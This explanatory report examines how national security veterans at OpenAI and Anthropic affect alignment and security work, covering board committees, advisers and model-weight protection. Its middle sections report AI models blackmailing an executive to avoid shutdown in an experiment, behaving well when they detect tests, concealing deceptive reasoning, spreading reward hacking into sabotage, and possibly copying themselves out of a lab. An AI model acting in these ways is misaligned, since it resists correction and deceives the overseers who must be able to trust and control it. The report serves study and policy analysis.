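# Do national security veterans strengthen or crowd out alignment work at frontier AI labs?

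## Who are the national security veterans at frontier AI labs, and what do they do there?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Since 2024 both have recruited people who held senior posts in the American military, the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, the nuclear weapons administration or the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates defence and foreign policy. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Dan Driscoll left his post as Secretary of the Army in September 2026 and was working for OpenAI two months later.

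Observers disagree about how national security veterans affect a lab's safety work. Some expect them to make the labs take spies, hackers and weapons more seriously, since former officials have spent their careers thinking about these threats. Others expect them to turn the labs toward competing with China, at the expense of work on keeping AI systems under human control. The disagreement dates to Nakasone's appointment, which Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, opposed at the time. The veterans' effect depends largely on their posts, because a director who votes on whether to release a model has power over decisions that an adviser can only comment on.

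### The basic terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to get a faulty program through its tests, an aligned assistant repairs the program. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, with or without an outside attacker. A misaligned assistant might delete the tests and report success. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, as would happen if the assistant copied itself to machines its operators could not reach.

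*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately do with a model, as when a criminal gang uses one to write software that locks up a hospital's records. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. A foreign intelligence service that copied them could run the model on its own computers without the developer's safeguards. Theft of weights is therefore a security failure that can lead to misuse, whereas a misaligned system can do damage without a thief or attacker.

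A *national security veteran* is someone who held a senior post in the military, an intelligence agency, a defence or nuclear security department or a national security council before working for or advising a lab. This excludes many people with government experience. Dean Ball, for instance, advised the White House on AI from its science office, and according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he went on to lead a team shaping OpenAI's frontier AI policy and internal governance. That job may matter a good deal to alignment, but Ball is not a security veteran under this definition. The largest count in circulation, from a campaign group called the Revolving Door Project, is of over 100 former senior Biden officials who joined the AI industry. It covers the whole industry and is not limited to people who held security posts.

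The people discussed here work for OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may well employ national security veterans too, so this group does not necessarily represent the industry.

### Oversight at OpenAI: Nakasone and the Safety and Security Committee

Nakasone has more direct formal power over what a lab releases than any other veteran named here. He helped create US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks, and led it for longer than anyone else while also running the NSA. OpenAI (2024) gave reasons for his appointment that were almost all about security: protecting its training supercomputers and "sensitive model weights", and using AI to detect attacks on hospitals, schools and financial institutions. OpenAI said his "first priority" would be to join the board's Safety and Security Committee.

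That committee was then about two weeks old. OpenAI (2024) had set it up on 28 May with five of the company's technical leaders and four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. It was weak because it could only make recommendations to the full board, which would decide. OpenAI also planned to consult two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, so the committee had ties to security veterans before Nakasone arrived.

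In September 2024 the board turned it into an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Nakasone kept his seat. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. That wording leaves it a little unclear whether the committee could act alone. By February 2025 OpenAI (2025) was saying that the committee itself had the authority to delay releases, and that November Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel that could halt the release of a system it found unsafe.

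The legal rules governing the committee changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and secured conditions. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), the corporation's directors must consider "only the Mission", not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The rule extends to everything the committee's members decide. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, counts twenty concessions in the two states' agreements and ranks this rule as the most important. Delaware's attorney general also secured advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according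 to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Today the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the Foundation describes its remit as governance over safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since joined it. Kolter has no seat on the corporation's board, but SecurityWeek reported that he is allowed to attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

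The committee can examine the company's safety processes and delay a model's release. Its powers, as OpenAI describes them, do not include choosing what researchers study, allocating computing power or setting the security budget. But the power to delay gives it some indirect influence over all three, since a lab that wants to launch must first do whatever work the committee finds missing. Its scope also extends beyond the matters Nakasone knows best. Kolter told the Associated Press, in the interview that Fortune carried, that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. How much the committee has used its formal authority is a separate question.

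Nakasone has one vote among several on OpenAI's board. He was still a member in November 2026, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which describes a Financial Times investigation.

### Oversight at Anthropic: Fontaine and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Richard Fontaine became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2025. Anthropic describes the Trust's role as "selecting members of Anthropic's Board of Directors, and advising the Board and leadership". Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and has worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and for Senator John McCain. He also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Fontaine would strengthen the Trust's ability to guide the company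 through decisions that affect "the global balance of power".

The Trust is a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which pay nothing and mainly let the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. When the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to what became a seven-member board, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors were now a majority.

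The trustees do not run Anthropic. When the company first described the Trust, it said that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in "day-to-day decisions" or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the board would make the consequential decisions. The trustees receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. They can also choose directors who will press management on extreme risks. Anthropic's examples were careful evaluation of future models for catastrophic risks and security good enough to withstand a nation state. The Trust's brief therefore covered both sides of the present dispute before Fontaine joined it.

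The Trust's limits became clearer when Anthropic prepared to go public in the autumn of 2026. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class T shares generally carry a vote only on the directors the Trust elects. On other stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a company formed by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves and would have to work through the directors.

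Stockholders can also change the Trust without its consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, and the original design raised the required supermajority as the Trust's power grew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. He thinks the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This is one commentator's view, but it is consistent with the Trust's main power, which is choosing directors.

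To hold back a model by formal means, Fontaine would therefore have to persuade his fellow trustees to elect or replace directors, who would then have to overrule management. Nakasone would need only a majority of a small committee. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

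Fontaine can influence Anthropic more quickly through advice, which the trustees give on what the company calls "critical decisions", particularly those about the risks and social effects of AI. The four trustees in mid-2026 were Fontaine, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the economist Ben Bernanke. Cuéllar then left the Trust to run Anthropic's global affairs, and the Trust began looking for a replacement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Fontaine was one of three trustees until it found one.

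### Policy and government partnerships

The veterans in policy jobs are employees who answer to management. Tarun Chhabra is the most senior of them at Anthropic. His title is head of national security policy, according to a February 2026 biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He was previously deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and before that its director of strategic planning.

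At OpenAI the policy veterans include Sasha Baker, formerly a senior policy official at the Pentagon, and Thomas Lind. Lind came from a post as head of policy and senior adviser in the office of the National Cyber Director, the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He is a borderline case because that office is neither an intelligence agency nor the NSC, but his work there was close enough to theirs to include him.

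People in such jobs draft what a company tells governments about export controls, military use or model testing, and they can argue for a position inside the company before it becomes public. None of these titles gives its holder a vote on a release or puts them in charge of researchers or the security budget. Any influence they have comes through persuasion, so it is hard to see from outside.

Katrina Mulligan's job at OpenAI is closer to the customers. The Washington Times (2025) described her in June 2025 as the company's head of federal partnerships and a veteran of the defence and intelligence communities. She said then that she was working on four projects involving the National Labs, the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and the industrial base. In a more recent advertisement for a head of government cyber work, OpenAI says its government team helps agencies "transform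 how they work through secure, compliant AI tools". It also describes drawing on its research, security, product policy and legal staff to help public-sector defenders protect their networks. A partnerships chief can therefore create demands on researchers' time without having any authority over them. A job description cannot show whether such demands have taken staff or computing power away from alignment work.

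### Advisers

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with eleven members. The table lists each member's most relevant former post.

| Member | Former post |
| --- | --- |
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri, member of the Select Committee on Intelligence |
| David S. Cohen | Deputy Director of the CIA |
| Richard Fontaine | NSC and State Department official |
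| Christopher Fonzone | General Counsel to the Director of National Intelligence's office |
| Lisa E. Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, first Trump administration |
| Josh Hodges | NSC senior director for the Western Hemisphere |
| Jill M. Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, Biden administration |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer |
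| Dave Luber | Director of Cybersecurity at the NSA |
| Patrick M. Shanahan | Acting Secretary of Defense |
| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana, chairman of the defence appropriations subcommittee |

Eight of the eleven members are veterans in the strict sense. The other three, Blunt, Kuiken and Tester, did their security work in Congress. Fontaine is the only member who also has a formal role in Anthropic's governance.

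Anthropic describes the council's remit mostly in terms of how AI can be used. Members are to help the company support the United States and its close allies in "maintaining enduring technological advantages in an era of strategic competition". They are to help find and develop applications in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, deepen partnerships with government, and develop standards for responsible national security use. The announcement gives them no decision-making power. The council includes two former heads of the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, who could tell Anthropic a great deal about nuclear misuse. The announcement mentions Anthropic's work with government on nuclear safeguards, but as something the company was already doing.

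Driscoll's job at OpenAI, announced on 2 November 2026, is advisory too. As Army Secretary he had overseen nearly a million soldiers and, according to Business Standard, pushed the service to adopt new technology faster and reform how it buys equipment. He is now senior counsellor for national security modernisation, a new post. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026), he advises OpenAI's leaders and outside partners on how AI can improve national security and cybersecurity, and helps the company's teams understand what security organisations need. These duties do not include a say over research, security spending or releases.

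In *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), Gwanhoo Lee, who teaches information technology at American University, said that OpenAI hires significant officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with government agencies. The job description at least partly supports this commercial explanation of the appointment, because the role is about getting governments to use AI.

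### Inside the security departments

Other former officials do day-to-day security work. OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security in August 2025, and it has also hired from the CIA, as Constantin reports. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. Most of these people are unnamed, and some may have been too junior to count as veterans in the sense used here. But unlike Driscoll, Chhabra and the advisory council, a head of corporate security runs a department, so a former official in that post could directly change how a lab guards its buildings, staff and secrets.

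## How could their arrival strengthen alignment work, and how could it displace it?

The case for hiring national security veterans begins with the claim that alignment work achieves little unless the lab also guards its secrets, though guarding secrets is not itself alignment work.

### How veterans could strengthen alignment work

Suppose a lab trains a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, and also screens conversations, closes suspicious accounts and restricts the tools the model can use. A foreign intelligence service that copies the weights can run the model without the screening or the restrictions. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but the service can probably remove them. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a post on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers, points out that the standard methods for training a model's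 behaviour make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. These methods work just as well for someone who wants the opposite answers.

OpenAI made a version of this argument when it appointed Nakasone, calling the security of its systems "central to achieving our mission". Theft could also leave a lab less time to fix a model. A lab with a lead over its rivals can hold a model back for some months while researchers work on it, but it loses much of that freedom if a rival can copy the model. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that opposes a race to superintelligence, treats the theft of model weights as a significant threat to an American lead and warns that capable states may steal them despite stringent security.

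Alignment work needs security if its results are to last, but security cannot replace it, because even perfect security does not make a misaligned model aligned.

Veterans might also help to contain such a model. Intelligence agencies have long experience of employees who pass background checks and betray their agency anyway. They limit each person's access, record what people do and look for unusual behaviour. The same precautions make sense for an AI agent that writes code inside a lab. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which Fontaine heads, compares a model to a trusted insider when it writes training code and helps evaluate its successor. Such a model could plant a hidden flaw in the successor, or overlook one.

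In a June 2025 experiment described in the paper, Anthropic researchers put leading models in a simulated company and let them read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and could use this to avoid being shut down. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers accepted that so many cues were unlikely to occur together in a real deployment. Still, CNAS recommends that agencies prepare for a model working against them. Human testers would get the same access as such a model and try to do harm without the safeguards catching them. Former counterintelligence officers ought to be good at this. Good network security would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the lab, which may be impossible to reverse, according to the paper.

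Lab managers may also listen to veterans when they would not listen to alignment researchers. They might need persuading because, according to the CNAS paper, the companies are competing for market share and managers find it hard to justify moving scarce staff and computing power to problems that may only arise later. A retired general who says that a safeguard is inadequate is difficult to dismiss. When OpenAI appointed Nakasone, Senator Mark Warner, then head of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him a "huge get" and said that nobody in the security community was more respected, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024).

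At least one AI safety organisation has acted on the same belief. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, founded a Washington institute to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Its director, Isaac Harris, served 23 years in the Navy and advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security (CAIS, 2026). Harris may well get meetings that a machine learning researcher would not. It is less clear that he will use them to talk about alignment, since a respected veteran can press a government to adopt AI faster as easily as he can press it to be careful. The institute's first topics include securing advanced models and how military users test them, and Harris said he worried that the national security agencies risk "falling behind" the labs.

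### Misalignment without an adversary

Comparing a misaligned model to a treacherous employee is useful. According to CNAS's own paper, many of the same tools detect and limit both misaligned models and models that an enemy has tampered with. But the paper also shows where the comparison fails. It says that misalignment can emerge from training "without any adversary involved" and may grow worse as models become more capable.

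One of their examples is an AI agent that learned to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent reached it every time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and nothing in its training could have revealed the difference. An investigator looking for a saboteur would have found none, and making the agent more capable would have helped it reach the right-hand end faster without correcting its goal.

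A misaligned model may also behave well whenever it detects a test. On some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that it might be being tested over 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more. The comparison with a spy still holds here, because spies also behave well when they are being watched.

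The comparison between a deceptive model and a disloyal employee fails over what to do after catching one. An agency that catches an employee plotting can dismiss him, and the example may deter others. Labs can sometimes catch a model planning to deceive by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. But if the lab then trains the model to stop writing such things, the model may deceive people just as often and leave no trace of it. CNAS therefore warns government buyers against penalising developers for visible bad reasoning. Some models also learn to cheat on their training tasks, and the habit can spread into sabotage and deception elsewhere. CNAS describes how researchers stopped the habit from spreading by telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable, a remedy few security officers would think of.

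Insider-threat practice can help a lab notice and contain a misaligned model, but it does not provide a method for training a better one. CNAS recommends that the government treat alignment as a distinct area of expertise and hire people who know the research. That recommendation seems to apply at least as well to a lab, which still needs alignment specialists if it appoints a general.

None of the paper's three authors held a senior security post, and CNAS says that its publications reflect only their authors' views, so the paper is weak evidence of how Fontaine or Nakasone thinks. But critics who expect the whole profession to overlook misalignment overstate their case, because a national security think tank published a competent account of it, and the retired general Jack Shanahan was among those who commented on the paper.

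### How veterans could displace alignment work

The simplest worry is that security work could take resources from alignment work. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) raised a similar concern about countries two years before Nakasone's appointment, saying that an "AI cold war" could divert resources from existential risks and other pressing problems. The same could happen inside a company. An engineer building access controls has less time to build tools that detect deception, and a committee discussing Chinese hackers has less time to discuss a model that cheats on its tests. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that extreme security, such as cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely, could be expensive and put off talented people.

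Whether this harms alignment depends on whether the total time spent on safety work grows. Suppose staff at a hypothetical lab spend 100 hours a week on safety, with 60 going to alignment and 40 to security and misuse. A veteran arrives and persuades management to double the total to 200 hours, with 80 going to alignment and 120 to security and misuse. Alignment's share falls from 60% to 40%, but it still gains 20 hours a week.

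This is *relative crowding out*: alignment's share of the hours has fallen, although its number of hours has not. A critic could correctly complain that alignment has lost a third of its share, and management could correctly reply that it has gained a third more hours. *Absolute crowding out* would mean that the hours themselves fell, which happens only if the share shrinks by a larger factor than the total grows. Here the total doubled, so the share would have had to fall by more than half, to below 30%. At 25%, for instance, alignment would have had only 50 hours.

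The distinction matters because relative crowding out may do no harm. If a lab had badly neglected its security, most of the new hours should go to security. But 80 hours of alignment work may still be too few, either because alignment might have reached 90 without the veteran or because more capable models might need 150. Some hours are also hard to classify, since an engineer who monitors a coding agent for sabotage is arguably doing both kinds of work. Hours also don't measure authority, since a team could double in size while losing its power to delay a launch.

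Another worry is that veterans will bring habits of thought from security work that don't fit alignment problems. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of twenty-five statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media, finds two main ways of talking about AI. Some speakers name concrete adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, while others describe risks and propose ordinary preventive rules. Someone who has spent a career on the first approach will tend to ask who might attack, even when a failure involves no attacker, as with the agent that missed the coin.

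But the armed forces also have a long tradition of studying failures that no enemy caused. In 1991 a software timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. CNAS says that incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing. A veteran of that work would probably already know that a machine can fail without an enemy's involvement. So the worry applies more to some veterans than to others. Nakasone spent much of his career facing human opponents in computer networks, while the two former heads of the nuclear weapons agency on Anthropic's advisory council ran an organisation that had to guard against accidents as well as enemies.

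### Treating AI as a matter of national survival

Critics also fear that veterans will make it seem necessary to rush. Securitisation theory, from international relations, describes how this might happen. Its classic statement is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival, but asked how people come to see an issue that way. Someone with authority declares that something people value, the *referent object*, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take extraordinary measures they could not otherwise justify. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which applies the theory to AI policy, stresses that the theory treats security as a status people give an issue, not an objective condition.

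In the case that worries critics, the thing to be protected is the United States, the threat is a Chinese lead in AI, and the extraordinary measure is speed. A former general has the kind of authority needed to persuade people of the threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create a "nearly irresistible argument" against meaningful regulation. Executives could use the same argument against a researcher who wants to delay a launch. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, makes the argument almost directly: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS itself warns about misalignment but still calls the urgency of recent American policy appropriate, so people can evidently understand the problem well and still want to move fast.

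Under this theory, talk of survival can lead to caution as well as haste. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* notes a tension between treating AI as a national security issue and treating it as a threat to humanity as a whole. If humanity is what needs protecting and AI is the threat, the extraordinary measure might be a halt. A veteran who made that case could be very effective. *When is securitization morally required* goes further and argues that leaders are sometimes obliged to treat a threat as grounds for extraordinary measures, depending on the evidence and on what they have already tried through ordinary politics.

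*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* also acknowledges that the theory gives limited insight into what institutions do after they accept a threat. This gap matters here because a lab's executives may talk constantly about China while its alignment team grows, so their speeches are poor evidence about its staffing.

The LessWrong post raises a related worry about secrecy. Its author expects that under defence contracts, people with security clearances will be able to draw on everything public researchers discover, while public researchers will not be able to see what the military builds with it. Lab researchers who train models to avoid dangerous behaviour might then be developing methods that someone else uses to train for it. The author admits to knowing of no public sign that the labs have shared their weights with the military, and allows that people in the armed forces might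 push for alignment instead. The argument's weakness is that no outsider could ever refute it, as the post more or less says. It also concerns military contracts, which a lab can sign without hiring veterans.

### Nakasone's appointment as a substitute for expertise

A lab might also hire a security expert, describe the appointment as a step for safety, and still lack the alignment expertise it needs. OpenAI's appointment of Nakasone in 2024 raised this suspicion. *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision* (Roytburg, 2024) reported that the committee he joined replaced a safety team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit. Axios reported Warner's praise alongside criticism from Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's long-term AI safety research and accused the company of putting speed first. A board committee cannot do a research team's work, even if both have "safety"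 in their names. OpenAI's announcement of Nakasone's appointment did not mention alignment research.

Warner valued Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity, election security and competition with China, and praised his "very realistic eye" for the challenge China poses. Roughly these same qualities worried critics of the appointment.

Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, called Nakasone's appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". Given his history with the NSA, he was almost certainly objecting to surveillance. He could have made the same complaint about a company whose models were perfectly aligned, so his statement has no bearing on whether Nakasone would crowd out alignment work.

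Commenters on LessWrong addressed the question more directly. One welcomed the emphasis on security but could not tell whether it was more than symbolic. Another observed that OpenAI kept adding eminent directors who knew little about machine learning. If engineers believed a new system was unsafe, these directors would have to decide whom to trust because they could not judge the evidence themselves. That objection was reasonable in June 2024, but it is somewhat weaker now that Kolter and Christiano, who can judge such evidence, sit on the committee.

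### Two positions outside the dispute

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, reject the choice between security and alignment. They argue that talk of an arms race and talk of existential risk do the same damage by giving AI companies an excuse to replace established safety engineering with vaguer methods of their own, a practice they call *safety revisionism*.

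Khlaaf and Myers West use "established safety engineering" to mean a procedure that grew up around nuclear power. Society first decides how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within the accepted limit by making a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Industrial standards can set exact numbers. At the strictest level that Khlaaf and Myers West list, a safety system may fail no more than one in 10,000 times that people need it.

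AI labs have borrowed the term "safety case." Khlaaf and Myers West object that labs use it for claims such as a model not causing a large-scale catastrophe, without quantifying them or defining catastrophe. They also think that officials who rank security threats above safety hazards will make national security worse, because the threats and hazards interact. For example, a commercial model inside a military system gives attackers new ways into that system, and an attack could cause it to pick unlawful targets.

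On this view, alignment researchers are partly to blame, and the useful veterans would be those who had certified weapons or aircraft and insisted on the same standards for AI. The demand for explicit thresholds is reasonable, and alignment claims should meet it too. The claim that loss of control is mere speculation is harder to accept. CNAS reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, the model sometimes made claims to users that its written reasoning contradicted. CNAS adds that the traditional methods work because engineers can trace the rules in conventional software, which they cannot do with a trained neural network. Labs probably need both traditional certification standards and new alignment research.

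The other position is that these appointments change very little. On this view, a lab decides what to build and whom to sell it to, then hires people whose names will reassure customers and officials. One LessWrong commenter compared OpenAI's board to that of Theranos, the failed blood-testing company, which also had famous directors, and suggested that Nakasone's arrival might signal nothing of substance. Others thought OpenAI wanted government contracts. The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, five months before he joined. If this position is right, labs could still change a great deal, but because of something else, such as competition, new laws or a serious incident.

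### What each view predicts

People who think veterans strengthen alignment work and people who think they displace it both expect labs to spend more on security, so an increase in that spending would not settle the question. They disagree about what happens to alignment work as that spending rises, and about the reasons labs give for moving quickly.

| View | Security and misuse work | Alignment work | Public arguments and launches |
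| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans strengthen alignment | Grows, and the lab applies the new controls to its own models as well as to outsiders | Hours hold steady or rise, and specialists keep their authority | Leaders discuss loss of control alongside foreign threats, and delay launches over either |
| Veterans displace alignment | Grows, mainly against foreign and criminal attackers | Share falls; in the worst case hours and authority fall too | Leaders cite China as a reason to launch sooner or to oppose regulation |
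| AI Now: both kinds of talk weaken safety engineering | Labs run more general tests but set no numerical limits for specific uses | May well grow, without making any particular system demonstrably safe | Leaders cite both an arms race and existential risk while promoting military use |
| The hires change little | Follows incidents, customers and laws, much as at labs without veterans | Shows no break when veterans arrive | Leaders make the same arguments before and after the appointments |

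## Have the labs become better at protecting model weights and secrets?

National security veterans should be most likely to improve a frontier lab's defences against spies and thieves. The labs probably guard their model weights better than they did in 2024, but they have been much less successful at protecting their code, internal messages and private meetings. The executives who run OpenAI's security do not appear to be national security veterans.

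### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss lab security mostly use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including lab staff and six government specialists in information security. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees. Its scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

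| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Two-step logins; staff get only the access they need |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme; sweeps for hidden devices where the weights are |
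| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network; protection equal to that for top secret material |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. An attacker needs only one way in, so strong network security does not make up for an employee who takes bribes. Insiders first appear as a threat to defend against at SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at SL2. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from "the national security community".

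Veterans should matter most at the upper levels. SL3 calls for a security team with concrete experience of the most persistent attackers, such as state hackers, and SL4 for experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. Few people have this experience without having worked for a government. But SL4 also requires the team to have enough authority to refuse colleagues' requests to compromise on security, and hiring a former intelligence officer does not give it that authority.

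### Where the labs stand

Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people trying to make SL5 possible. In a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, she estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were far behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of models that labs use internally, put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

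AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* is less generous, and guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2. It calls Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 "totally credible", but considers SL2 too low to prevent misuse of current models. All these estimates come from outsiders, and Thiergart stressed that the labs do not publish where they stand. The estimates are consistent with a rise of about one level between 2025 and 2026, though the difference could also come from different people making the guesses. None of them puts a lab at a level that would stop a determined state. Specialists were still working out what stopping one would require in 2026, when the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared.

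A lab also has to keep improving its security to stay at the same level, because RAND defines the levels by the attackers they stop, and attackers are getting better. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. AI systems probably account for some of that fall. A lab could therefore add many new controls in a year without becoming harder to steal from.

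### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

The best-documented improvement is Anthropic's. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that its safety framework requires for models above a certain level of danger. Anthropic applied them because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model was that dangerous.

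According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added more than 100 controls under the security half of the standard, which concerns the theft of weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must now log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which it considers its most unusual measure.

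That limit works because model weights are very large. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, and the lab allows only one megabyte a second to leave. A thief who got past every other defence would still need about 23 days to copy the weights, and the lab would have that long to detect the theft through its monitoring. The same limit would slow down a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out of the lab. Anthropic called its version preliminary and did not say how low the limit was.

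ASL-3 leaves out the attackers that veterans know best. It covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack widely without targeting Anthropic in particular. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines these insiders broadly, as anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Those employees still need a second person's approval, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop them.

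That exclusion dates from 14 May 2025. Before then, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the policy exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exemption in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic could not have met the old version, and points out that many attackers can hack an insider's account, so excluding insiders also excludes some outsiders. Anthropic's reason for leaving out the strongest attackers was that the model should add little to what they can already do. That argument is fair for a state with its own weapons laboratories but weaker for an employee, who could sell the weights to anyone.

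Anthropic later went somewhat further. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes software controls that meet one of RAND's requirements for SL4, and limits on outgoing data that fall short only because the company enforces them in the network instead of in hardware. None of this is strong evidence that Anthropic was influenced by its advisory council, which it announced three months after ASL-3 took effect.

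### OpenAI's tighter access

OpenAI has published less, and what outsiders know comes largely from a November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by NDTV, and OpenAI's replies to it. OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work, and told Reuters it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people familiar with the company said it had not done so before, even for the closed environments where researchers test new models.

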